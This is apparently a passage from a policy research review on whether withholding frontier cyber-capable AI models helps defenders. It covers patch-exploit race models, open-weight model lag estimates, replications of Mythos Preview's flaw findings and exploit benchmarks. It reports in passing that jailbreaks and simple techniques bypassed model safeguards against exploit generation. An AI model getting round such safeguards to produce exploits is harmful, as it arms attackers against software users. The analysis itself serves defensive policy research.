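If attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer window adds almost nothing. When $s$ is 4, a developer that never publishes does about two percentage points better than one that publishes after six months. Faster defensive work helps much more. When $s$ is 2, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance from 43 to 49 per cent, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 63 per cent.

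The same formula can describe slower kinds of defence. If a protective measure took five years on average to put in place, a two-year window with $s$ at 0.95 would give a head start only 16 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window would give one 17 per cent of the time. But the formula counts only complete success, so it leaves out the benefit of a late defence that still shortens the exposure.

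### The race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the defensive work step by step. A developer first chooses how long to give defenders exclusive access to a new AI model. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for at most 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and can then attack every week. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it is using.

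A patch protects users only once they install it, and they do so over about nine weeks. The researchers take this figure from industry data, and better AI does not speed up installation. The attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, instead of discovering it independently.

The paper's success rates show why giving both sides a better model may not help. In the table, the old model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the new one is Mythos Preview. The figures are average times for a single flaw, calculated from those rates. They leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from the patch.

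| Who has the new model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides have the new model, the attacker saves more than four weeks and the defender three. The attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three, and users still have to install the patch once it ships. When only the defender has the new model, the patch ships earlier on average, but the exploit is still ready first in nearly half of cases.

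Landolt and colleagues say that the capability gap between attacker and defender matters more than the level of capability. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's total loss hardly changes, from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone also produces no gap, so it denies an advantage to the defender as well as the attacker.

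The developer in this game weighs the defender's welfare against a cost for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the developer's best choice is a 24-week window. To test this kind of result, the researchers took the case of a single flaw and randomly varied the success rates 150 times for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. Early release to defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the step, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

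That range is less reassuring than it sounds because nobody observed the success rates. The researchers asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted to act as different security experts, to estimate them from test results and developers' own reports. The random variation reflects how much these simulated experts disagreed. If GPT-5.1 is systematically wrong about how long it takes to test a patch, all five may share the mistake, and the variation between draws would not include that error.

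The game's design also favors early release. The attacker cannot get the new model or anything equivalent until the window closes, so a window can hardly hurt the defender except through the cost of delay. The researchers had no public data on that cost. They report that early release remains best across the range of costs they examined, but the best window length changes with the cost, so they do not present 168 days as a precise recommendation.

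### What happens when the assumptions change

The most important difference between the two models is whether attackers can find substitutes. They can in Commey's model, but in the game designed by Landolt and colleagues they have only the previous generation until the window closes. For Mythos Preview, a window of 168 days from its announcement on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a partial match, at the end of August. With a 168-day window and $m$ at 2, the head-start formula gives a 60 per cent chance of success if attackers cannot find a substitute, 50 per cent when $s$ is 0.95, and 31 per cent when $s$ is 4.

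With Commey's constant rates, attackers who still have no substitute are as likely to find one in the twelfth month as in the first. Open-weight developers may be more regular, since AISI put their lag in hacking skills at four to seven months. If a substitute always took exactly six months, defenders with $m$ at 2 would finish first 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if its arrival were random with the same average and the developer never published. But constant rates also let some defenders finish within days. If approval and testing always take two months and the whole job still averages six, the chance of a head start drops from 43 to 35 per cent, with $s$ at 2 and a six-month window. The two corrections work in opposite directions, and it is not obvious which is larger.

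Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a company publishes a model's weights, both groups can download them on the same day. If that were the only way to get a substitute, both groups would find one at the same rate, and restriction would give sophisticated attackers no advantage in access. Restriction would therefore help them only if they had routes that defenders cannot or will not use, such as theft, or if defenders took longer to get a downloaded model working.

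Neither model includes leaks from the chosen defenders. A larger programme protects more systems but gives attackers more places to steal from. Suppose, as an invented example, that each partner leaks the model, or a way into it, at a rate of 1 per cent a year. Fifty partners add 0.5 to $s$, which lowers the six-month baseline from 52 to 48 per cent. Five hundred partners add 5 and lower it to 25 per cent. The larger programme could still be better if it protects much more than twice as many systems, but the developer could not tell without knowing both the leak rate and the coverage.

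The defenders' speed probably changes too. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with limited repair capacity that gets worse at choosing what to fix first when too many flaws arrive. A powerful model could then delay important fixes by finding thousands of other flaws. But defenders might work faster if the developer announced a release date, as a software company does when it faces a deadline in the analysis by Arora and colleagues. Both AI release models omit this effect.

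### Which inputs could be measured

The speed of deployment is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A developer could record when each partner got access, when it shipped a patch and how many users had installed the patch a month later. Landolt and colleagues found that the results of the game between patches and exploits were most sensitive to how quickly defenders write and test patches, and these records could replace GPT-5.1's guesses about those steps with real times. Researchers could also compare companies, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does with the published flaws of firms inside and outside Project Glasswing.

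Researchers could also update Ozment's count by asking software makers how often a second person reports a flaw before the fix is out. If reports overlap much more than they did in 2004, Rescorla's objection to searching for flaws is much weaker. AI developers could measure how often their safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work and how long defenders wait for an exception, which would help show how much the restrictions slow defenders.

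The rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes is much harder to measure. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate, but spy agencies don't disclose when they steal a model, and an attacker may need months to turn a downloaded model into a working operation. Commey lists this rate among six inputs that nobody has measured. Another is how many opportunistic attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do. Researchers could observe this directly only after a developer had published the weights.

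## Measurements of how soon open models catch up

Researchers measure the lag by picking a score on a test and counting the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to pass certain scores on several tests when it came out on 12 September 2024. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

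A small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 on a general capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Of those two, only Gemini 3 Pro had reached Kimi's score, so the lag was five months. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, which is within Epoch's margin of error, it would have matched GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months.

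The method also measures only past gaps, because it counts a gap only once an open model has closed it. An estimate from July 2026 therefore describes how long open developers took to match the closed models of the previous winter. AISI warned that its July figure did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

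### General ability

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by an average of three months on its general index. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January. Epoch rescored many older models between the two estimates (OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147), so the extra month is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

A comparison on 17 separate benchmarks gives longer lags. It measures the time between a closed model passing a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same one. Open models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Both gaps were smallest when R1 came out and have grown since.

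The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science, programming and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time, so this claim implies a lag of at most two months.

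### Hacking ability

AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, which range from ones suited to someone with technical training but little knowledge of security to ones suited to an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

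The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main range requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

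Other groups get similar results by other methods. CAISI combines several hacking tests into one measure and puts GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. It found open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier, Barry reported in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

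### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first strong open model after GLM-5.2, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step range on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The assessment does not give a lag in months, but judged by its best run, Kimi K3 caught up with the closed models in July, although its average run was still behind theirs.

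The evidence on GLM-5.3 conflicts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. If the two are equally capable, the lag is under five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous.

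Epoch's estimate is less dramatic, since six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 therefore probably has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but less of it.

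The result for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is clearer. On three new ranges with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in late October and published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the jumps of that spring, but K3.1 Pro repeated them on roughly the usual schedule. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

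| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Overall ability of GLM-5.2, CAISI | July 2026 | 6 |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, CAISI | July 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking, short tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
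| Hacking, simulated networks, GLM-5.2, AISI | July 2026 | almost 7 |
| Hacking, length of task, The Decoder on Lyptus | 2026 | 5.7 |
| Hacking index, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Hacking, new simulated networks, AISI | December 2026 | about 5 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from contamination. If a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train their models on similar problems. Both raise scores more than they raise ability. Closed developers can do this too, but open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that their public scores are inflated more. CAISI's results also suggest this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private CAISI test, in which models translate a program into another language, they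 scored 42 and 78. The contrast between the two tests is much weaker when GLM-5.2 is compared with Claude Opus 4.8, so one pair of tests is limited evidence.

How soon open models catch up also depends on the length of the task. On AISI's range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long operation. Kimi K3 showed a similar limit in a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Open models may therefore match closed ones at finding flaws some months before they match them at using flaws in an attack.

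Testers may also get less out of an open model than a determined attacker would. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Budget could matter far more than prompts. In the Lyptus study, the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the effect of five times the tokens matched about ten months of progress. If open models respond to extra spending in the same way, an attacker with money could make up the whole lag with an older model.

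The choice of closed model has the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter. Most estimates compare open and closed models by release date, but developers have working models before then, and some models never reach the public. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test described above, CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21, the publicly available Opus 4.8 a score of 38, and the restricted Mythos Preview a score of 57. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with publicly available models would miss about half the gap. Every lag in the table would be longer if measured from the day a company first had the ability in-house. But the window opens only when defenders learn of the ability, so the announcement date is usually a better starting point for measuring it.

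### Free weights and cheap use

Published model weights are free to download, but running a large model is expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need 2.8 terabytes of memory, which would take nearly 90 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. In April, Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 high-end Nvidia chips, at around $10,000 a day. If cost scales with parameter count, K3.1 Pro would cost about $3,500 a day. Lambert warns that his numbers are rough, but they are enough to rule out running the model on a home computer.

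Most users would rent, and renting is cheap. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a 45th as much. A full run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, though it also made less progress. These prices wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a criminal who hopes to make thousands of dollars from a successful attack.

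A company that rents out servers can see what its customers ask for and close their accounts, if it chooses to, but it can't do this when the model runs on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. The list runs to the end of October 2026 but doesn't update that finding. The leading open models have grown since then, from Kimi K2's 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, but that is little evidence of how good the small ones have become. If the finding still holds, attackers with only a gaming computer wait up to a year for a model that matches the frontier, compared with about half a year for attackers with rented servers.

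### What shortens the lag

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is the shortcut American companies complain about most. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks it probably explains much of how open developers keep up. He also thinks it is becoming less important, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success.

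An April 2026 White House memorandum argues that distilled models look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

The restriction of Mythos Preview offers a rough test of whether open developers depend on copying the best model. Only about 50 organisations had access to it, so rivals could not easily collect its answers in bulk. Its public relative, Fable 5, was offline for most of June and had classifiers to detect distillation. AISI's December result suggests that open developers still took no longer than usual to reach this level of hacking ability. They could have learned from other strong models on public sale,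 such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test shows only that withholding the top model did not visibly slow them down.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is more direct. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reports that part of this training was practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2 scored 21 on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, and Z.ai reports 54 for GLM-5.3. The two scores come from different testers, but even a rough doubling in two months is remarkable with the same base model.

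Moonshot did the same. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and it appeared only three months after K3. An open developer that already has a good base model can therefore catch up on a particular skill much faster than it could train a new model from scratch.

Open developers also learn from each other. Lambert says Chinese laboratories build on methods their competitors publish, while technical secrets in Silicon Valley spread through conversations between friends. He expects this publishing to make new techniques standard faster in China, but does not estimate how many months it saves.

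Theft and leaks could eliminate the wait for whoever gets the model file. They would not affect any of the estimates above, because a spy agency that steals a model has no reason to publish it or enter it in a benchmark. The measured lag is therefore the longest a capable thief would have to wait, but it does not indicate how many thieves succeed.

### What lengthens the lag

American companies have far more computing power than the developers of the leading open models. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Lambert would have expected the American advantage in computing power to widen the gap, and is struck to see only fairly small margins.

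Epoch's data support Lambert, at least for general ability. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Even if training became 60 times more efficient every year, the fastest rate in the range given earlier, it would have become only seven times more efficient in that time, which is too little to explain the elevenfold difference. Moonshot may have had help from distillation, the index may overstate its model's ability, or Epoch's figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, may be too high. Under any of these explanations, a large advantage in computing power did not keep an open model far behind for long.

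Open developers can also lengthen the lag themselves, by weakening a model's capabilities before release or by waiting to publish its weights. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on its ranges, so the reduction either was modest or affected skills that those ranges hardly test. People who hold the weights might also be able to train the skill back in. Moonshot published the weights of each of its last two models within two weeks of unveiling it, and Z.ai did much the same with GLM-5.3.

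### How the forecasts have done

In February 2026, Lambert expected the best open models to stay 6 to 9 months behind. The estimate of 6 to 18 months quoted earlier appeared in his newsletter in April. That spring, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that Chinese open-weight equivalents would take 12 to 18 months.

For hacking, the shortest of these forecasts has been the most accurate. AISI has since put the lag at 4 to 7 months and at about 5 months, and Epoch has put it at 6 to 7. Lambert's April range counts from when a capability appears inside the closed laboratory, some time before any announcement. Adding a month or two to the measured lags to account for this would put most of them just inside the bottom of his range. Nothing measured so far supports the top of it. Clark's forecast looks at least half a year too long if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as an equivalent, but it could still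 be right under a stricter standard, such as matching the best closed model on every kind of attack.

Lambert also predicted in April that open models would soon fall further behind in overall ability but stay fairly close in programming. It is not clear that the overall gap has widened. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Lambert had warned that this index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

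### Compared with one to two years

The longest lag in the table is 10 months, and the estimates for hacking run from four to about seven. If a developer withheld a model for two years and open developers kept up their recent pace at hacking, attackers would have an open equivalent for the last 17 to 20 months. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a window of four to seven months prevents 15 to 25 per cent of the later harm if defenders start work at once, compared with 39 to 63 per cent for a window of one to two years.

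In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 12.6 months on average for a substitute, which also looks too long. If they waited for an open model, they would wait about half as long, and some of them have faster ways to get a substitute. A year is more realistic for people who can only use models that run on their own computers.

How much of this applies to biology is unclear. AISI says that its results allow no conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. General science tests can't show whether an open model is months behind or hardly behind at all on the laboratory knowledge that matters for a weapon, because the scores are too close together. On one set of graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 got 91 per cent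 and Mythos Preview got 93.

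## Tests of whether the withheld ability was already available

A model can lead its rivals by months on a benchmark and still give attackers little they don't already have, in which case withholding it gains no time. In April 2026, several security companies tested whether this was true of Mythos Preview, using the few flaws that Anthropic had publicly described, for which fixes were already available.

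### The replications by AISLE and Vidoc

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes a deliberately narrow test. AISLE gave eight models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It explained where the function's input came from and asked the models to look for security problems. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

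Results were very different for a subtler flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120b produced a complete explanation of it, and Kimi K2 produced a partial one. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, labeled the OpenBSD code robust. AISLE had also given the models a hint about what kind of error to consider.

Vidoc Security, which sells a competing product, left more of the work to the models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. It paired two closed models sold to the public, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with opencode, a free program that lets a model read files and run commands. Vidoc chose the file, the model divided it into pieces, and a separate copy of the model searched each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw, and another in the cryptography library Botan, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the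 OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. On two other flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL, both models got close but misidentified the problem. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

Both companies sell systems built around models, and both conclude that the system matters more than the model. AISLE published its full transcripts, though, so outsiders can check what it asked. The press coverage went further than either company. One example is The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the article reports most of the caveats. Fort writes that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable, and objects only to the suggestion that nobody else can do what it does.

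### Finding the right place to look

AISLE had made the task much easier by choosing the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another company that sells code-scanning tools, measures how much this helped. Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Given the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, none found either flaw reliably. GPT-5.4 listed the FreeBSD flaw first in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else. When Semgrep supplied just the function, both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time.

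Semgrep gave Opus 4.6 the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw, and the model missed the flaw in all eight runs. Vidoc started from the same file but had the model split it up and search each piece, and the model found the flaw in all three runs. Three runs are very few, and the companies scored answers differently, but the results suggest that a simple procedure can do much of the narrowing that AISLE did by hand.

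AISLE later scanned whole codebases. *System Over Model* reports that a tool AISLE has since released for free found the FreeBSD flaw again, using models as small as GPT-OSS-20b, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. It does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle, after the showcase flaws were gone. Either company may have found others that are still secret, so the tie is weak evidence about which system is better. But it shows that an outside team could find new flaws in software that Anthropic had already searched.

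### False alarms

Searching everywhere produces false alarms, which the first replications did not count. After AISLE published its results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. AISLE then gave the repaired function to seven models. They reported a flaw that was no longer there in 13 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem on a large codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model catches all ten. If it also flags 1 per cent of the sound functions, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only one report in eleven is real. At the 68 per cent rate from AISLE's test, about one report in 680 would be real. That test was unusually hard because the repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty one, so the rate on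 ordinary code is probably much lower.

Larger models make this mistake too. In another AISLE test, more than 25 models read a piece of code that looks dangerous but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 passed, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models failed.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* said after the launch that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos Preview was wrong. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May. Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model reported in open-source software and rated as serious, and 90.6 per cent were real. This figure is not directly comparable with the results of AISLE's test, because it is the share of reports that were right, while AISLE measured the share of sound code that models wrongly flagged. But a system that flagged sound code anywhere near as often as the small models did could not have scored 90.6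 per cent across more than 1,000 projects.

Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, says that models' speculative findings usually far outnumber the solid ones, and that Mythos Preview is a clear improvement. One reason is that it can combine several flaws into a working demonstration. This proves the flaws are real, so a model that builds exploits well also needs less human help to discard false alarms.

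### Building a working exploit

The withheld model's lead was largest at this stage. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the kernel (core) of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, they gave each model an input that triggers it and two hours to turn that input into an exploit, a way of running forbidden code. They first switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder to write, then switched them on and repeated the successful cases.

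*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on the 41 Chrome flaws described earlier, with all the browser engine's defences on. Each model had the published fix and three attempts. The benchmark scored 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The last column of the table counts the flaws on which a model completed the final step.

| Model | Access in spring 2026 | ExploitGym, defences off (of 898) | ExploitGym, defences on | ExploitBench (of 41) |
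|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 157 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with filters | 120 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Public, with filters | 54 | 3 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public, with filters | 15 | 0 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open weights | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.6, which reliably found the showcase flaws for Vidoc, could exploit hardly any of the flaws in ExploitGym. The open models were further behind. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.1 could trigger 13 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K2.6 could trigger 16, but they almost never got beyond triggering them. Similarly, in Anthropic's own comparison, quoted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while its predecessor produced two.

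More time did not close the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept adding successes. Better tools helped only a little. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's own coding tool, which cut the cost per attempt by about four fifths but added only one completed exploit.

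GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the ability was not exclusive. OpenAI released it in the same month as the Mythos announcement, and with the defences off it came close to Anthropic's model. But Wang and colleagues tested it under a programme that removes the safety filters for approved researchers. With the usual filters on and ordinary prompts, 88.2 per cent of attempts ended before the model took any action, and none of the others made progress towards an exploit. An ordinary customer would have needed a jailbreak to use the ability. In practice, both companies were withholding a similar ability, Anthropic by choosing its users and OpenAI by filtering requests.

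Both benchmarks start from a known flaw, and neither tests whether an exploit would work reliably against a real target. Anthropic and OpenAI employees also helped write *ExploitGym*, though the academic authors designed the tests. The results still fit Anthropic's statement in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit them as effectively. AISLE and Vidoc had shown the part about finding flaws but had not tested the part about exploiting them, because neither tried to build a working exploit.

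### Older models with better tools

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses For Vulnerability Discovery*, provide stronger evidence than the replications, because nobody told their system where to look. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and divides the work among several copies of it. People usually write harnesses by hand, but Liu and colleagues built a program, AgentFlow, that designs them automatically. It represents a harness as a network of agents, runs it on the target program, monitors how the target behaves, and changes the network accordingly. Earlier systems of this kind used only whether an attempt had passed or failed, which gave little indication of what to change.

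Kimi K2.5, a mid-tier open-weight model, was already free to download before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With AgentFlow's harness, it found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. According to O'Connor and Roccia in *Mythos*, an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Google confirmed two of them as critical flaws that would let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. Chrome is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, so finding new flaws in it is much stronger evidence that the ability was already available than finding a published flaw again.

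Other harnesses have also found new flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, 2026) reports 29 flaws in 12 open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed all 29. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant found more than 100 serious flaws in two days while investigating a source code theft, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.

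Harnesses seem to help less with exploits, though the evidence is mixed. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness built to attack web applications, which are usually easier targets than a browser engine. It produced working exploits for 4 of 25 applications, and for 10 when the researchers told it where the flaw was, so locating the flaw remains a large part of the problem even for a system built to write exploits. The harness still struggled with flaws that required a login or several steps.

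Restricting a new model does not stop people from building better tools for an old one. The lags in the previous section compare models, mostly with standard tools, so attackers with a good harness could gain a particular ability before any open model catches up by that measure. Toner's worry about new techniques that improve existing models has partly come true for finding flaws. But defenders outside Glasswing can use the same harnesses, so which side gains more depends on who builds them first and who has the staff to deal with the results.

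### Who was denied what

The restriction hindered expert attackers the least. In April they could find flaws with public models, throw out the false alarms themselves and write exploits by hand, as they always had. The restriction denied them a large saving in labour and some of the hardest flaws.

That saving could matter a great deal to organised criminal groups. They can hire an expert to build a harness, but the number of people who can write a browser exploit limits how many attacks they can prepare at once. Mythos Preview would have eased that limit. Neither the open models of the spring nor Kimi K3 in July could have done so. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap with Mythos Preview by August.

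Novices probably lost the most from the restriction. O'Connor and Roccia, who have not used Mythos Preview, argue for calm because all of this was possible before and the new model only reduced the engineering required. But someone who cannot build a harness, recognise a false alarm or finish a half-working exploit needs a model that can do all three, and in April the public could not get one without safeguards.

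Nobody has measured the effect on novices directly. In every test here, either security professionals or an automated program operated the model, and no test compared what untrained people could do with Mythos Preview to what they could do with a public model. The protection also depends on good tools staying hard to use. AISLE's scanner and opencode are already free, and once one expert packages a harness that works with an open model, a novice can download the harness and the model.

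## Tests of how quickly a published fix becomes an attack

A restriction protects people mainly by giving software makers time to fix flaws, but, as Rescorla pointed out, attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published fix. Security specialists call a flaw an n-day if its fix is public but not yet installed everywhere, and a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

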